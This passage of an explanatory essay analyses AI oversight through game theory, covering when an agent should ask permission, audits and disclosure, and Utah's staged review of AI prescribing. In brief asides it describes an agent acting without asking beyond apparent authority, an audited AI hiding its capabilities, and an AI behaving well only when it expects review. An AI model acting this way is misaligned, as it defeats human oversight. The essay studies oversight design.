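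An agent that is certain never gains from asking, so the game protects users least when the AI is confident and wrong, which is when they most need to stop it. Brunnermeier suggests designing financial AI to treat its instructions as evidence about an unknown aim and to infer the regulator's preferences from what the regulator does. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal aims, so the system could become certain of the wrong one.

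Private information gives the AI another reason not to ask. Suppose the agent has compared the files and knows that the folder is a duplicate, while the user sees only its name and would refuse to delete it. An agent with exactly her aims then serves her better by deleting the folder without asking, but to her this looks the same as an agent exceeding its authority. She would approve if the agent could show her the comparison, but some of what an AI knows is harder to show.

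### When a request is a warning

In Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human and the AI each have information the other lacks. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see. The operator knows how much she cares about speed and damage, but the robot lacks that information.

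If the bracket is sound, the plan is worth 430 to her. If it is broken, she loses 840 on average. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it is broken, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she infers nothing from being asked, she will approve. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her to approve doesn't ask, even when it knows the bracket is broken. The stack will then probably fall, although both wanted to avoid that.

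Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. She will then stop it whenever it asks. The robot thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that she minds the damage enough to stop it, but when the bracket is broken, asking still saves an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320.

In this model, trusting the robot a little more can also leave the operator worse off. If she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above 34 per cent, she would stop the robot whenever it asked, whether or not she understood the request as a warning, so the robot would have a reason to ask. At 30 per cent, she trusts the robot just enough that it has no reason to ask.

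A request is no longer a useful warning if the robot asks too often. Suppose 1 bracket in 20 is broken, and the robot asks about all the broken ones and some of the sound ones. The user should stop it only if more than 34 per cent of its requests concern broken brackets. The share falls below that once the robot asks about more than roughly a tenth of the sound ones. An agent that asks about everything to be safe can therefore teach its user to approve every request.

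Tong also considers repeated interactions between the operator and the robot. The operator can learn from accidents that the robot's plans are dangerous, but only after the damage is done. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore it this time, so that she is better informed next time. This is worthwhile if the future harm it prevents outweighs the burden of asking.

In all these games, the AI wants what its user wants, even if it is unsure what that is, so they don't show that a system with conflicting aims would defer. Such a system would have no reason to ask the user, and a rule that forced it to ask would help only if the user could judge its requests. Brunnermeier points out that someone who can't understand an AI's proposed trade will approve it blindly, which makes a person liable for the trade without giving anybody control over it.

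### Proving what one knows

Akerlof's market failed because sellers couldn't prove that their cars were good. When sellers can prove quality, they tend to reveal private information without being required to. Suppose five developers sell AI systems worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to a customer, and each can prove its system's value through a free audit. If none of them published an audit, customers would pay the average, 6. The developers with systems worth 10 and 8 therefore publish theirs. The remaining three systems are worth 4 on average, so the developer whose system is worth 6 publishes too. The last two are worth 3 on average, so the developer whose system is worth 4 also publishes. Customers then know that the developer who hasn't published has the worst system.

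This process can stop early if proof is expensive. If an audit costs 1.5, the developer whose system is worth 4 would keep 2.5 after paying for it but could get 3 by staying silent. Customers then can't tell the two worst systems apart. Customers also learn less from silence if they think some developers cannot prove their claims, which is often true of claims about an AI system's aims.

Some kinds of proof can be easier with AI systems than with people. A developer can let an auditor run a copy of its system thousands of times, whereas an employer can't test a job applicant this way. But the copy may recognise the audit or hide what it can do.

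Someone may also keep information secret because the other side could use it against them. In the earlier model of war, one side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the other put that chance at 40 per cent, and the truth was 55. If the first side revealed its plans, both might agree on 55 per cent and make a deal. But suppose seeing the plans would let the other side prepare, reducing the first side's chance to 30 per cent. The first side could then expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a fight instead of 0.44, and would have to accept a worse deal, so it keeps the plans secret and the two sides fight.

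Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied a solution for AI agents that can read each other's programs. An agent can commit to revealing its information only if the other's program meets certain conditions, such as a commitment to a fair split. In the example, the first side would reveal its plans only to an opponent already committed to dividing the pot 0.54 to 0.46. People can sign contracts to the same effect, but they need a court to enforce them. The solution works only if agents can predict each other's behaviour by reading the programs, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

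### When a well-informed adviser does harm

The ability to prove things can also leave people worse off. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, and chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none. Each cell lists the defender's utility first and the attacker's second.

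| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| None | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker gets 0.5 on average from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack. It therefore chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

The defender could instead have an AI adviser that knows whether she is strong, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for her at the time. When she is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away and she gets 3. When she is weak, the adviser stays silent, but the attacker now knows that silence means weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5, so she would be better off without the adviser even though it is competent, honest and on her side.

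She would get 2 again if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing. Intending to stay silent wouldn't be enough, because whenever she turned out to be strong, the adviser could do better by speaking. A ban on such disclosures could provide the commitment if the attacker believed that everyone obeyed it.

Advice that only the user sees can also hurt her. In another of their games, she faces one of two equally likely situations and can either guess which one it is or decline to guess. The attacker chooses between a harsh move and a mild one. A wrong guess gives her −10. A right guess gives her 2 against the harsh move and 4 against the mild one, while declining gives her 1 against the harsh move and 3 against the mild one. Without advice, she declines. The attacker then prefers the mild move, so she gets 3. With an adviser that knows the situation, she always guesses correctly,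 because a right guess gives her 1 more than declining, whichever move the attacker makes. But the attacker prefers the harsh move against a correct guess, so she gets only 2.

Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to show that such cases exist, so we can't infer from the examples how common such cases are. Both examples also require the attacker to know about the adviser. In a pure conflict, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, private advice can't hurt the person who receives it.

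In pure conflicts, advice that reaches both sides can help neither. Suppose two people are looking for a treasure in one of two places and share it if they look in the same one. Without advice, each gets half of it on average. If only one knows where it is, that person averages three quarters. If an AI tells both, each still averages half. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result for pure conflicts where the two sides lack computing power instead of information. If an AI gives everyone the same advice and this always enables a defender to find her best strategy, an attacker with at least her computing power can use it to find his own.

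An AI can sometimes avoid this by revealing only the facts that help the defender, but working out which facts those are can be extremely difficult. Another approach is to find out who the user is. Some companies initially give their most capable models only to approved users, and an AI could ask questions that a genuine victim could easily answer. Attackers can invent answers, though, so questioning works only if the AI can check the answers or if pretending takes a lot of money or effort.

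### Granting permission in stages

Utah is using staged permission to let AI prescribe medicine. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, as Sunil reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin.

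*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each prescription after it takes effect. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Only the first stage can prevent harm. How much harm the later stages reveal depends on how common errors are. The table assumes that physicians notice every error they review.

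| True rate of errors | Chance of finding at least one in 100 patients | Chance of finding at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If 1 prescription in 100 is wrong and physicians notice only half the errors, the chance of catching at least one during the first stage falls from 63 to 39 per cent. They may well become less attentive after approving dozens of good prescriptions in a row. The state could test this by slipping in a few prescriptions with known mistakes. Physicians will also miss an error if they rely on the same incomplete answers from the patient as the AI did.

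The weekly samples matter most when something changes. Suppose the service treats 200 patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and a software update raises the error rate to 1 in 20. Each sample has a 64 per cent chance of including an error, so physicians would usually find the problem within two weeks. By then, around 15 patients would have received a bad prescription. Returning to the first stage after every major update would protect those patients but take more of the physicians' time.

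Random samples also help against an AI that behaves well only when it expects a review. Such a system could pass the first two stages just by knowing that physicians review everything. It can't do this in the third stage if it can't tell which prescriptions they will check.

Some problems won't appear at any stage. A one-year pilot can't show harm that takes longer to develop. The first 500 patients may differ from later ones. Patients may also learn which answers get them the prescription they want, which is an example of the Lucas critique. A record of acne prescriptions is weak evidence of how the AI would handle other drugs.

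An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that people can disagree about whether such stages are enough. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and about 10 per cent after that. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which defends the pilot, notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter making this recommendation. Hooper Lundy also reports that comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions put the known incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about common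 errors, but a 10 per cent sample would miss most rare ones.

The limit on what the AI may prescribe therefore reduces the harm from errors that reviews can't rule out. Even if reviewers found no errors in 500 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 170. At that rate, there would be about 60 errors among 10,000 patients, which might be acceptable if the worst result were irritated skin, but not if a wrong prescription could kill.
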